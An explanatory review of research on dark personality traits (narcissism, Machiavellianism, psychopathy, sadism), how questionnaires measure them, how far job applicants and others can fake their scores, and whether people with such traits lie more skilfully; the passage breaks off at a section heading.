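# Faking and Detecting Dark Personality Traits in High-Stakes Screening

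## What are dark traits, and how are they measured?

Dark traits are personality tendencies that lead people to use, hurt or disregard others for their own ends. They include callousness, manipulation, entitlement and enjoyment of cruelty. In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy as the Dark Triad, and later researchers added everyday sadism to make the Dark Tetrad. The traits matter in deciding whom to hire, release from prison or trust with power, and candidates who have them often have good reason to hide them. Some writers now propose screening the people who would control advanced AI. However, most of the evidence comes from students, ordinary workers and prisoners, and very little from powerful people.

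### The traits and their common core

Narcissism combines an inflated view of oneself with a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration. People with grandiose narcissism are confident, dominant and attention-seeking. People with vulnerable narcissism are also self-important, but they have low self-esteem and are envious and easily offended.

Machiavellianism is named after Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote *The Prince*. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a belief that manipulation works, a cynical view of human nature and a readiness to put expediency above principle. In theory, Machiavellians are patient and self-controlled, and cheat when it benefits them.

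Psychopathy has a callous-interpersonal side, which covers lack of empathy and guilt, shallow emotion, superficial charm and manipulation, and an impulsive-antisocial side, which covers recklessness, rule-breaking and a lack of long-term goals. Workplace studies often make a similar distinction between primary and secondary psychopathy. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, describes the primary kind as cold, fearless and calculating, and the secondary kind as impulsive, hostile and sensitive to stress. The two sides tend to occur together. The essay *What is malevolence?* describes this as mildly reassuring, because impulsive and antisocial conduct does not help anyone win or keep power. People who have the callous-interpersonal traits without much of the impulsive-antisocial ones are harder to screen for.

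Sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering, whether one causes it or watches it. Its ordinary forms, such as enjoying humiliating others, are called "everyday sadism" to distinguish them from sexual or criminal sadism.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a single disposition, the Dark Factor or D, underlies them all. D is a tendency to pursue one's own gain at others' expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. They modelled the idea on general intelligence, which psychologists infer from correlations between scores on different mental tests. Each trait also has features that D does not cover. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026) note in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* that some researchers doubt psychology needs D. On the rival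 view, the common core is simply the low end of Honesty-Humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality.

These traits are all matters of degree. A high score is not a diagnosis, and whether someone counts as a "psychopath" or "narcissist" depends on a chosen cut-off, which greatly affects how many people qualify. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that put 4.5% of adults in the psychopathic category across all instruments, but only 1.2% on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which trained assessors score from an interview and a file. Dark sentiments are also common among ordinary people. Of more than 37,000 respondents to a 16-item questionnaire on D, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with one statement does not make anyone a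 sadist, but these responses suggest that there is no clear boundary for a screen to use.

### Questionnaires and other methods

Most research on dark traits relies on self-report. Respondents read a list of statements and usually rate how much they agree with each. Researchers then total or average the responses for each trait.

| Questionnaire | Items | Measures | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
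| Short Dark Triad (SD3) | 27 | The Dark Triad | "I like to get revenge on authorities." |
| Short Dark Tetrad (SD4) | 28 | The Dark Triad and sadism | "Watching a fistfight excites me." |
| Dirty Dozen | 12 | The Dark Triad | "I tend to manipulate others to get my way." |
| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | 26 | Primary and secondary psychopathy | "For me, what's right is whatever I can get away with." |
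| Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) | 40 | Mainly grandiose narcissism | "I like to be the center of attention." |
| Mach-IV | 20 | Machiavellianism | "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there." |
| Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory (FFMI) | 52 | Machiavellianism | "I am not an ambitious person." (agreeing lowers the score) |

People can easily see which answers an employer would like, but the short scales have weaknesses even when respondents are honest. In *Measuring the dark triad*, Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) review the scales' internal consistency, which measures how closely the items in a scale are related, from 0 to 1. Researchers usually look for about 0.7. The SD3 scales score between 0.68 and 0.78. The four psychopathy items of the Dirty Dozen scored only 0.44 to 0.64 when the test was new, although later work found 0.71. The SD3 also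 leaves out vulnerable narcissism.

Machiavellianism and psychopathy can be hard to distinguish with questionnaires, even though theory describes Machiavellians as self-controlled and psychopaths as impulsive. Knitter and colleagues cite an analysis of several questionnaires in which the two traits shared nearly 80% of their variance, meaning that people's scores on one closely tracked their scores on the other. This is partly because older Machiavellianism scales pick up poor impulse control. In the SD4, which has newer Machiavellianism items, the overlap with psychopathy drops to between 18% and 24%, though psychopathy and sadism share 38% to 45%.

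The developers of the FFMI went back to the concept of Machiavellianism. *Development of a Five-Factor Model Measure of Machiavellianism* reports that experts rated the typical Machiavellian on thirty narrow traits, which yielded a profile of thirteen that combined low agreeableness with high conscientiousness. The developers wrote 201 items to match this profile and cut them to 52 after two studies with 710 online participants. The final version has three parts: antagonism, agency (roughly, drive and self-assurance) and planfulness. Most findings about "Machiavellians" predate this test, so they may apply less to the patient schemer than the label suggests. O'Boyle and colleagues also observe that Machiavellianism scales measure the willingness to manipulate people but not the skill.

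Four other methods rely less, or not at all, on candidates' descriptions of themselves. In an interview, someone questions the candidate and judges the answers. In an expert rating such as the PCL-R, a trained assessor scores the person against fixed criteria. Observer ratings, or informant reports, come from the person's colleagues, friends or relatives. Machine inference uses software to estimate traits from writing, speech or online behaviour.

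### What the scores predict when people have little reason to lie

Researchers usually express the link between a trait and an outcome as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If tall and short people were equally punctual, height and punctuality would correlate at 0. The correlation between a test score and a later outcome, such as thefts at work, is called the test's criterion validity.

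O'Boyle and colleagues pooled studies from 1951 to 2011, covering 245 samples and 43,907 people. Participants in every study rated their own dark traits. The first outcome was job performance, for which the team accepted ratings by supervisors, peers or subordinates, and objective figures such as sales. The second was counterproductive work behaviour, deliberate conduct that harms an organisation or its members, such as theft, sabotage, bullying or unexcused absence. The table gives the observed correlations and, in brackets, estimates of what they would be if the measures contained no random error.

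| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive work behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.06 (−0.07) | 0.20 (0.25) |
| Narcissism | −0.02 (−0.03) | 0.35 (0.43) |
| Psychopathy | −0.08 (−0.10) | 0.06 (0.07) |

Together the three traits explained about 1% of the differences in performance between workers. They explained more of the differences in misconduct, 16% before correction and 28% after it, and most of that was due to narcissism.

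An employer has only the imperfect scores, so the uncorrected figures are the more realistic guide. Suppose that trait scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.20, a worker in the upper half on Machiavellianism has a 56% chance of being in the upper half on misconduct, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At 0.35, the figure for narcissism, the chance is 61%. The narcissism result is based on only nine samples, and their results varied widely. O'Boyle and colleagues estimate that in most settings the true correlation is between 0.03 and 0.66.

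The weak results for psychopathy are surprising, given its reputation. The samples may partly explain them. Many of the psychopathy studies tested police officers, soldiers and prison guards, often with an old clinical scale, and psychopathy had a weaker link to misconduct among people in positions of authority. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that people high in psychopathy who reach such positions may control their impulses better, or may misbehave in ways that the usual lists of misconduct leave out, such as provoking a suspect to justify using force. Some of these people may also have taken the test as job candidates and shaded their answers to look better. The few studies in the pool that used a dark trait measure for actual screening relied almost entirely on clinical psychopathy scales.

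*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and found that psychopathy substantially lowers task performance, reduces voluntary help to colleagues and the organisation, and increases counterproductive behaviour. Roth and Klehe contrast this result with the weak effects in the 2012 analysis. Secondary psychopathy, the hot-headed side of the trait, mostly had stronger effects than the cold side, so it accounts for more of the harm that researchers can measure. Cold, calculating people may do less damage at work, or less of their damage may be noticed, but a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

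Results also vary with the outcome studied. For crimes that led to arrest, *The Dark Triad of personality and criminal and delinquent behavior* (2025) reports correlations of 0.32 for psychopathy, 0.21 for Machiavellianism and 0.16 for narcissism. In *Dark Triad Traits and Workplace Bullying*, Sui, Malik and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between psychopathy and bullying others at work. That is large for this field, but the meta-analysis covered only nine studies and the margin of error ran from 0.28 to 0.71. The form of the trait also matters. Among the managers in *Linking grandiose and vulnerable narcissism to managerial work performance*, vulnerable narcissism predicted counterproductive behaviour after controlling for broader personality traits, but grandiose narcissism, the form the SD3 measures, did not.

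Some of these correlations are probably too high. The review *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* notes that most studies of dark traits in organisations are one-off surveys in which the same people report everything. Candid respondents are more likely than guarded ones to admit both callous attitudes and stealing from work, which produces a correlation even if the attitudes and the stealing are unrelated. Some questionnaires also ask about arrests or fights, so they count misconduct as part of the trait that is supposed to predict it. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025), in *Personality and job performance*, conclude that the six HEXACO traits explain more of the variation in job performance than the Dark Triad does.

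### Faking good, and how to count it

All this describes what the scores can do when little depends on them, but job candidates have more at stake. Everyone practises impression management, the effort to shape how others see them, and much of it is honest, like wearing a suit to an interview. Faking good is the narrower practice of deliberately answering or behaving in a way that makes one look better than one is. Navas and colleagues summarise the main theories of such deception in terms of capability, motivation and opportunity. A candidate must be able to tell which answer looks best, want the job enough to give that answer, and face a test that makes faking possible.

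One way researchers study faking is the instructed faking experiment, in which participants answer as if they badly wanted a job. Researchers then compare their scores with those from honest answers by the same people or a similar group. The difference shows how far people can move a score when they try, but not how many real candidates would fake or how much, since the participants risk nothing if they are caught.

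Applicant faking is distortion by real candidates with something to gain. To estimate it, researchers may compare applicants with people who already hold the job, or test the same people once as applicants and again when nothing depends on the result. The candidates' true traits are still hard to establish, because applicants may differ from employees in their actual traits as well as in what they admit, and a person who lied to get a job may keep lying after getting it.

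Both kinds of study usually report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. If honest respondents average 2.5 on a psychopathy scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, and fakers average 2.0, then *d* is 1, and the average faker scores lower than about 84% of the honest group.

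Judging a screen requires three more figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the screen flags. If it flags 60 out of 100 such people, its sensitivity is 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it clears, so a screen that clears 90 out of 100 of them has a specificity of 90%. The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the trait. If 30 candidates in 1,000 have it, the base rate is 3%. Dark traits are matters of degree, so all three figures depend on the cutoff for counting someone as having the trait. Faking mainly lowers sensitivity, because the screen clears candidates who have the trait but fake a low enough score.

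## How far can candidates change their scores on a dark trait questionnaire?

Psychologists have mostly studied this with experiments that instruct people to fake. Walker, Double and colleagues (2022) pooled the experiments on psychopathy in *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* Trying to look good lowered psychopathy scores by *d* = 0.40, so the average faker scored lower than about 66% of honest respondents. Secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile side, fell by 0.96, and primary psychopathy, the cold side, fell by 0.56. Both falls are larger than the overall one, presumably because the three figures come from different experiments, so people can lower their scores by more than 0.40. Walker and colleagues concluded that people can fake dark trait scores about as easily as scores on the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability).

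*Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality* (Walker and MacCann, 2024) reports that a search found 13 experiments on psychopathy but only four on Machiavellianism and two on narcissism. Results for the latter two traits could not be pooled. Some of the effects in those few experiments also ran opposite to the expected direction.

### An experiment on all three traits

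Walker and MacCann then tested the whole Dark Triad on 834 psychology students, who took part in class without payment. Software randomly assigned each student to one of six groups. Three groups described themselves, and three described a friend of the same sex and age who was not a romantic partner. Within each set of three, one group answered honestly, one imagined that the questionnaire was part of the selection for a job the person described really wanted, and one imagined the same for a job that person really did not want. The researchers chose this design so that students would decide for themselves how much to change their answers.

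The students completed four questionnaires. The Pathological Narcissism Inventory has separate scores for grandiose and vulnerable narcissism. A 19-item version of the Levenson scale divides psychopathy into egocentricity, callousness and antisocial behaviour. The other two were the Dirty Dozen and the Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory (FFMI). The table compares the honest groups with the groups that wanted the job. A negative shift means that the latter presented themselves as less dark.

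| Scale | Honest self-reports (average) | Self-reports for a wanted job (average) | Shift in self-reports (*d*) | Shift in reports on a friend (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandiose narcissism | 3.26 | 3.20 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 2.76 | 1.91 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Narcissism (Dirty Dozen) | 2.65 | 2.19 | −0.52 | −0.48 |
| Machiavellianism (FFMI) | 2.96 | 3.44 | +1.42 | +0.62 |
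| Machiavellianism (Dirty Dozen) | 2.21 | 1.71 | −0.62 | −0.71 |
| Egocentricity (Levenson) | 1.84 | 1.67 | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| Callousness (Levenson) | 1.66 | 1.47 | −0.30 | −0.86 |
| Antisocial behaviour (Levenson) | 2.32 | 1.59 | −1.16 | about −1.2 |
| Psychopathy (Dirty Dozen) | 1.87 | 1.33 | −0.85 | about −0.9 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are recalculated from the averages and standard deviations that Walker and MacCann publish, because the figures they give, −1.35 and −1.21, do not match those averages and standard deviations.

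The small drops in self-reported egocentricity and callousness do not show that the items are hard to fake. Students who answered honestly averaged 1.66 on callousness, on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to go lower. Students who wanted to avoid the job averaged 3.58. A candidate with an honest score of 3 could drop two points, more than three standard deviations, just by rejecting every callous statement. The average shift therefore mostly reflects people whose honest scores were already low. The candidates an employer most wants to catch have higher honest scores and could lower them more, but the experiment does not measure how much they would.

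Faking also made some of the scales look more reliable. The internal consistency of the antisocial scale was 0.52 in the honest group and 0.89 among students who wanted the job, and that of the callousness scale was 0.55 and 0.83. Fakers probably gave the flattering answer to item after item, which made their answers more consistent across items. An employer who checked only this statistic would think the test had worked well.

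### Why some dark scores stay put or rise

Average scores for grandiose narcissism barely changed, whether students wanted the job or wanted to avoid it. One of its items is "I can usually talk my way out of anything", which could describe a swindler or a good negotiator. The standard deviation was 0.62 in the honest group, 0.72 among students who wanted the job and 0.92 among those who wanted to avoid it. This wider spread suggests that students disagreed about which answer an employer would like. If some raised their scores and others lowered them, the average would hardly change. Vulnerable narcissism is easier to recognise as a weakness. Its items include hiding one's needs for fear of seeming desperate, and students who wanted the job lowered their scores by more than a standard deviation.

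More surprisingly, students who wanted the job scored much higher for Machiavellianism on the FFMI. This is because the FFMI counts conscientiousness as part of Machiavellianism, so agreeing with "I work hard to pursue my goals" raises the score. Walker and MacCann point to earlier research in which FFMI scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.48 with self-discipline, competence and striving for achievement. In another experiment, people trying to look good raised their scores on those three qualities by 1.16 to 1.58 standard deviations. The students were therefore probably claiming to be diligent, which raised their Machiavellianism scores. Walker and MacCann analysed only the total score, so the students may also have hidden their antagonism while exaggerating their planning and drive.

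Dinić and Bošković (2026), in *Fake Good in the Dark Tetrad*, found a similar split between traits and also tested sadism. They asked 104 adults in Serbia to complete the Short Dark Tetrad (SD4) twice in random order, once honestly and once as if taking a test for a job. The same people answered both times, so differences between groups cannot explain the results. Under the job instructions, psychopathy and sadism scores fell, narcissism scores rose and Machiavellianism scores stayed about the same. The sample was small, and 87 of the 104 participants were women.

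Dolan (2026) gives the likely reasons in *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*. Participants may have seen the confidence and assertiveness in the narcissism items as assets at work. Newer Machiavellianism items are largely about strategic planning and emotional control, which few applicants would think they had to hide. Participants may also have already been hiding their Machiavellianism when they were supposed to answer honestly. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism exaggerated their warmth and cooperativeness less than others when the instructions changed. Dinić and Bošković suggest they wanted to stay believable, though this alone does not establish that Machiavellians fake more skilfully.

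Across the two experiments, fakers lowered their narcissism scores on the Dirty Dozen, raised them on the SD4 and left their grandiose narcissism scores on the longer inventory almost unchanged. An employer therefore cannot predict the effect of faking from the name of the trait, and has to look at the items. Faking on this trait matters because narcissism had the strongest link to misconduct in the studies that O'Boyle and colleagues pooled. If ordinary applicants also exaggerate their confidence, a high score becomes a weaker sign of narcissism.

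### Faking on behalf of a friend

Employers can also ask people who know the candidate, but Walker and MacCann's students faked their answers for a friend too. On most scales, they shifted their answers about as much for the friend as for themselves, but on egocentricity and callousness they shifted them about three times as much. On these two scales, their descriptions of friends started slightly darker than their self-descriptions and ended slightly more flattering. Walker and MacCann had predicted that people would fake more for a friend than for themselves, but when the aim was to get the job, they found this only for psychopathy.

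No real friend's job depended on these students' answers, and no employer could later blame them for a misleading reference. Real informants have a wider range of motives. Some like the candidate or expect a favour in return, and a manager may praise a troublesome employee in the hope that another organisation will take them. Others may want to damage someone they dislike. The students could also make a friend look worse, raising the friend's Dirty Dozen psychopathy score by 3.7 standard deviations when they imagined that the friend wanted to avoid a job. The experiment thus measures how far informants could distort a report, but provides little evidence of how accurate they are when they have no reason to distort it. An employer who lets candidates choose their own referees should still expect some of the distortion that affects self-reports.

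### What real applicants do

Everyone in these experiments was pretending. Real applicants might fake less because they fear being caught, or more because they need the job. Researchers have compared applicants with other groups for decades, though mostly on ordinary personality traits. In *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) gave a Big Five questionnaire to applicants and to people who already held jobs. The applicants distorted their answers more, some far more than others.

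The most relevant comparison for dark traits uses honesty-humility, the HEXACO trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, because people high in dark traits tend to score low on it. Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*, obtained data from an Australian consultancy that tests applicants for many employers. They matched 1,613 applicants by age and sex with 1,613 people who had completed the same 200-item questionnaire for confidential research. The applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on honesty-humility and 1.06 higher on agreeableness.

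To check whether the applicants were simply more honest people, Anglim and colleagues used data from members of both groups who later took another personality test purely for research. On that test, the differences between the groups largely disappeared, which suggests that the application itself had caused them.

In an earlier laboratory experiment that Anglim and colleagues describe, 185 students raised their honesty-humility scores by only about half a standard deviation when they imagined wanting a job, less than the gap between real applicants and non-applicants. The opposite was true of conscientiousness, which the students raised by about a full standard deviation, whereas real applicants exceeded non-applicants by 0.45 standard deviations in a 2006 meta-analysis and 0.77 in the Australian data. We therefore can't safely assume that laboratory experiments always exaggerate faking,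 although the samples differ too much for an exact comparison.

Honesty-humility is an imperfect stand-in for dark traits. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, argue that low honesty-humility differs from the Dark Factor both in theory and in data. A person could present themselves as modest and still admit to some callous attitudes. The 0.86 gap is a plausible size for applicant faking on a dark trait questionnaire, but it does not measure that faking directly.

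Other researchers have compared the answers people gave as job applicants with the answers the same people gave when nothing was at stake. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 such studies and found that people gave moderately more flattering answers as applicants. The difference was larger when people answered as applicants first. Those who have already answered candidly may feel obliged to give the same answers again, or may remember what they said.

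In *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same test honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how large a change counted as faking. Many applicants therefore appear to fake little or not at all, which can't be seen from the average change in scores.

Dark trait questionnaires lack comparable evidence, because the real-applicant studies above all used ordinary personality tests and the experiments on dark traits used students and other volunteers imagining a job. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, call for more research that follows real applicants, even for ordinary traits. What people fake also depends on whom they want to impress. In *People "fake-good" on personality self-reports more strongly in a job context*, 231 participants distorted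 many of their Big Five answers more for an employer than for a possible date. Results from simulated job applications may therefore be a poor guide to what a prisoner would tell a parole board, or what a candidate for high office would tell a vetting panel.

### How faking defeats a cutoff

Candidates who lower their scores by less than one standard deviation can greatly reduce the number of people a screen flags. Suppose 1,000 people answer a psychopathy questionnaire honestly, and an employer sets the cutoff to flag the highest 50, or 5%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. Then 1,000 similar people apply for a job, and each lowers their score by 0.40 standard deviations. Only about 20 of them, or 2%, still reach the cutoff, because doing so now requires an honest score at least 2.045 standard deviations above the average.

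If everyone lowers their score by 0.85 standard deviations, the number of people flagged falls by nearly 90%, to about six in 1,000. Scores on the Dirty Dozen psychopathy scale shifted by that much, and the honesty-humility gap among real applicants is close to it.

The FFMI would create the opposite problem. If we again assume that scores follow bell curves, the averages and standard deviations from Walker and MacCann's experiment imply that a cutoff flagging 5% of honest students would flag about 26% of those who wanted the job. Many of those flagged would probably just have claimed to be hard-working and careful.

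If everyone faked by the same amount, an employer could easily correct for it. Lowering the cutoff by 0.40 standard deviations would flag the same 50 people as if everyone had answered honestly. But applicants differ in how much they fake, so no single adjustment can restore the original ranking.

If a psychopathy questionnaire has an honest average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a cutoff of 3.32 flags the top 5% of honest scores. Anna would score 3.6 and Ben 3.2 if both answered honestly, so the screen would flag Anna and clear Ben. But if Anna lowers her score by one point, to 2.6, and Ben tells the truth, the screen clears them both. If the employer then lowers the cutoff by 0.20 points, to 3.12, to allow for the average amount of faking, the screen flags Ben, who answered honestly, and still clears Anna.

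*Do applicants fake?* found that faking changed the ranking of real applicants enough to affect who would be hired. Questionnaires that make candidates choose between equally attractive statements may reduce this problem, but standard agree-or-disagree scales offer little protection.

### Does faking destroy the link with later conduct?

Despite these examples, evidence on criterion validity suggests that applicants' scores still have some value. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025) gathered 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one sample had answered honestly and the other had a motive to look good. The motivated samples were real applicants in 25 pairs and, in the other 55, people whom researchers had asked to respond as if something depended on the result.

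The correlations between Big Five scores and outcomes were 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated samples, depending on the trait. The scores kept 64% to 72% of their validity. The loss occurred both in experiments and among real applicants, including when the outcome was a manager's rating of job performance. It was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability.

Faking lowered the correlations by 0.05 to 0.08, or around a third, since the figures imply that the honest correlations were only about 0.2. Speer and colleagues warn employers not to rely on validity figures that test publishers obtained from existing employees, who have less reason to fake than applicants do.

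If dark trait scores lost validity at the same rate, the correlation of 0.20 between Machiavellianism and misconduct would fall to about 0.13 or 0.14. A worker in the upper half on Machiavellianism would then have a 54% chance of being in the upper half on misconduct, instead of 56%. For narcissism, whose correlation with misconduct is 0.35, the chance would fall from 61% to about 58%. These are rough projections, since Speer and colleagues did not study dark traits, and the SD4 results suggest that faking may affect narcissism differently.

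Other research has also found that faking weakens personality scores without making them useless. A separate meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, found that validity was consistently higher when less was at stake. Dunlop and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review.

In the study most relevant to dark trait screening, Anglim, Lievens and colleagues (2018) followed people who had taken a HEXACO test, 260 as real applicants and 347 for research. About 18 months later, both groups answered a confidential survey about their conduct at work. Applicants with higher honesty-humility scores still reported less misconduct, and the scores were only slightly less valid than in the research group. However, participants reported their own misconduct, so anyone who lied on both the application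 and the survey would make the honesty scores look more accurate than they were.

A surviving correlation also offers only limited reassurance because it summarises everyone who took the test, while a screen depends on a small number of people at one end. Suppose Machiavellianism and misconduct correlate at 0.20, and the 5% with the highest honest scores all fake well enough to score exactly average, while everyone else answers honestly. The correlation falls only to about 0.18, a smaller loss than Speer and colleagues found for any of the Big Five, but a cutoff designed to catch that 5% would miss all of them. To judge how well a screen still works, an employer would need to know whether the people with the darkest honest scores also fake the most.

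## Do Machiavellian and psychopathic people fake better than others?

Clinicians have long expected people with dark traits to be unusually good at hiding them. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote that the typical psychopath "looks like the real thing" (quoted in Watts, 2015). But the idea that people with dark traits fake better combines four claims: that they are more willing to deceive, deceive more often, shift their scores further when they fake, and escape detection more often. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, since someone who lies every day may still lie badly.

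If Machiavellian and psychopathic candidates are more willing to fake but no better at it, an employer can expect to find many of them among the fakers, and a method that exposes ordinary fakers should expose them too. If they also escape detection more often, the method will more often miss the candidates the employer most wants to find.

### Willingness and frequency

The evidence that people with dark traits are more willing to deceive is fairly consistent. In *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions*, Bill, Melchers and colleagues (2020) asked people how they would behave in a job interview. In the largest of their three studies, 711 people, about half of them students, imagined that they had no job and had been invited to an interview by an attractive organisation. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they would use various kinds of deception, such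 as distorting an answer to suit the interviewer's reactions, and completed a nine-item Dark Triad questionnaire.

Intentions to fake correlated at 0.42 with Machiavellianism, 0.29 with narcissism and 0.21 with psychopathy. If Machiavellianism and intentions to fake both follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on Machiavellianism has a 64% chance of being in the upper half on intentions to fake. None of the three traits was related to honest impression management, such as drawing attention to real qualifications, so a general keenness to sell oneself does not explain the correlations with faking.

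Some of the 0.42 probably reflects overlap between the questions. One Machiavellianism item is "I tend to manipulate others to get my way", and people who agree with that can hardly say they would never mislead an interviewer. The figure for psychopathy may be too low, because its items had an internal consistency of only 0.55. But after Bill and colleagues controlled for Machiavellianism and honesty-humility, psychopathy and narcissism added almost nothing to the prediction. The interviews were also imaginary, and most participants expected to be fairly honest, with an average intention to fake of 2.20 out of 5.

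People with dark traits also seem to lie more often in daily life. In a study of 462 people, *Liar liar pants on fire* (Baughman, Jonason and colleagues, 2014) linked both psychopathy and Machiavellianism to a propensity to lie in several settings, including dating and academic work. People higher in psychopathy had more positive emotions about lying, while people higher in Machiavellianism put more mental effort into it. Motives may also differ by trait. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* reviews research linking psychopathy to lying for no reason, narcissism to lying for personal gain, and Machiavellianism to both self-serving lies and white lies.

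The same review cites evidence that people with higher dark trait scores think they are better at lying. This confidence could make them more willing to try, but it is a poor measure of skill. In a study of people pretending to be mentally ill, those with high psychopathy scores were more willing to fake symptoms and more confident that they could, but psychopathy was not significantly related to success.

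### Lying to people face to face

To measure skill at lying, researchers need to know when someone is lying and whether anyone believes the lie. Gordon Wright and colleagues designed the Deceptive Interaction Task (DeceIT) for this purpose. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) used it to study the Dark Triad in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*. They recruited 75 adults, who played in groups of five.

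Before the game, the participants stated whether they were for or against topical issues such as nuclear power and media censorship, so the researchers knew their real opinions. The five players then sat in a circle, each with a tablet. In each round, one player received a topic on their tablet, with an instruction either to lie or to tell the truth about their opinion. That player spoke for 20 to 30 seconds, and the other four judged whether the statement was true. The game lasted 80 rounds, with each player lying once and telling the truth once on each of eight topics. The best liars and the best judges could win £50.

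Wright and colleagues scored lying skill by comparing how often listeners believed a player's lies with how often they believed the same player's truths. Suppose listeners believe 60% of Clara's lies and 60% of her truths, but 50% of Dan's lies and 80% of his truths. Dan seems more honest overall, but Clara is the better liar because listeners believe her lies as often as her truths. The researchers scored overall credibility separately, since some people seem honest whatever they say.

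The listeners judged 51.5% of statements correctly, no better than guessing. Success at lying correlated at 0.10 with Machiavellianism, 0.06 with psychopathy and −0.05 with narcissism, and all three correlations could easily be due to chance. The Dark Triad was not significantly related to overall credibility either.

With only 75 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.32, but only about a 40% chance of detecting one of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for Machiavellianism, the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.13 to 0.32. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that Machiavellians are far better liars than other people, but they could be somewhat better or slightly worse.

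Wright and colleagues found that people who considered lying more acceptable lied more successfully, with a correlation of 0.25. They suggest that such people lie more and so get more practice. Machiavellianism correlated at 0.38 with finding lies acceptable, which might explain why some experiments find that Machiavellians lie well and others do not. But the team tested 20 correlations between five questionnaire scores and four measures of performance, and on average one in 20 will pass the usual test of significance by chance. The link between finding lies acceptable and lying successfully needs confirmation in a larger sample.

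Wright and colleagues review earlier experiments on Machiavellianism, which also had mixed results. One early study found that high Machiavellians lied more convincingly, but five others did not. A later meta-analysis found no evidence that Machiavellians were more skilled. The extra effort Machiavellians report may not help them much. In DeceIT, players took an average of 5.5 seconds to begin a lie and 4.1 seconds to begin a true statement, and those with a smaller gap between the two were harder to catch.

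*Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later study in which Andreea Turi, Laura Visu-Petra and colleagues used DeceIT in a maximum-security prison. They tested 80 prisoners and 60 people from the general community, in groups of six. In the community sample, dark traits made no difference to performance. In prison, people who scored higher on the Dark Factor and on psychopathy were worse at detecting lies, and Dolan reports no sign that they were better at telling them. Difficulty in describing one's own feelings was the trait associated with unconvincing lies. One might expect a link between dark traits and skilled lying to be clearest in a prison, where many people are practised manipulators, but this sample was also small.

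In *The Dark Triad and Faking Ability on Self-Report Personality Inventories*, MacNeil (2008) filmed 32 students trying to make a good impression and had 134 others judge how truthful they were. The speakers were divided into people high in psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism, and a control group. Raters found the psychopathy and narcissism groups more believable than the controls, and the Machiavellianism group less believable. However, each group had only about eight speakers, so one or two charming people could have changed its result. Narcissists may also do well in interviews for reasons other than deception, such as confidence.

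The polygraph offers another way to compare them, since it records bodily reactions and does not depend on charm. Raskin (1975), in *Psychopathy and Detection of Deception in a Prison Population*, gave polygraph examinations to 54 male prisoners classified by clinicians as psychopaths or non-psychopaths. The psychopaths did not beat the test. The finding is old and the sample was small, but it counts against the popular idea that people without guilt or fear can lie without any physical sign.

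All these tasks leave out part of what a manipulative person does. The players in DeceIT lied on instructions from a tablet, about an opinion nobody could check, to strangers who asked no questions. Outside the laboratory, people can choose when and to whom they lie, and can avoid anyone likely to catch them. Someone with average skill at lying could still deceive successfully by choosing the right moment and the right person.

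People with dark traits do not appear to be more intelligent than others either. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three traits, except that people high on the impulsive-antisocial side of psychopathy were slightly less intelligent. The evidence is much thinner for narcissism and Machiavellianism (15 results each) than for psychopathy (192).

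### Shifting questionnaire scores further

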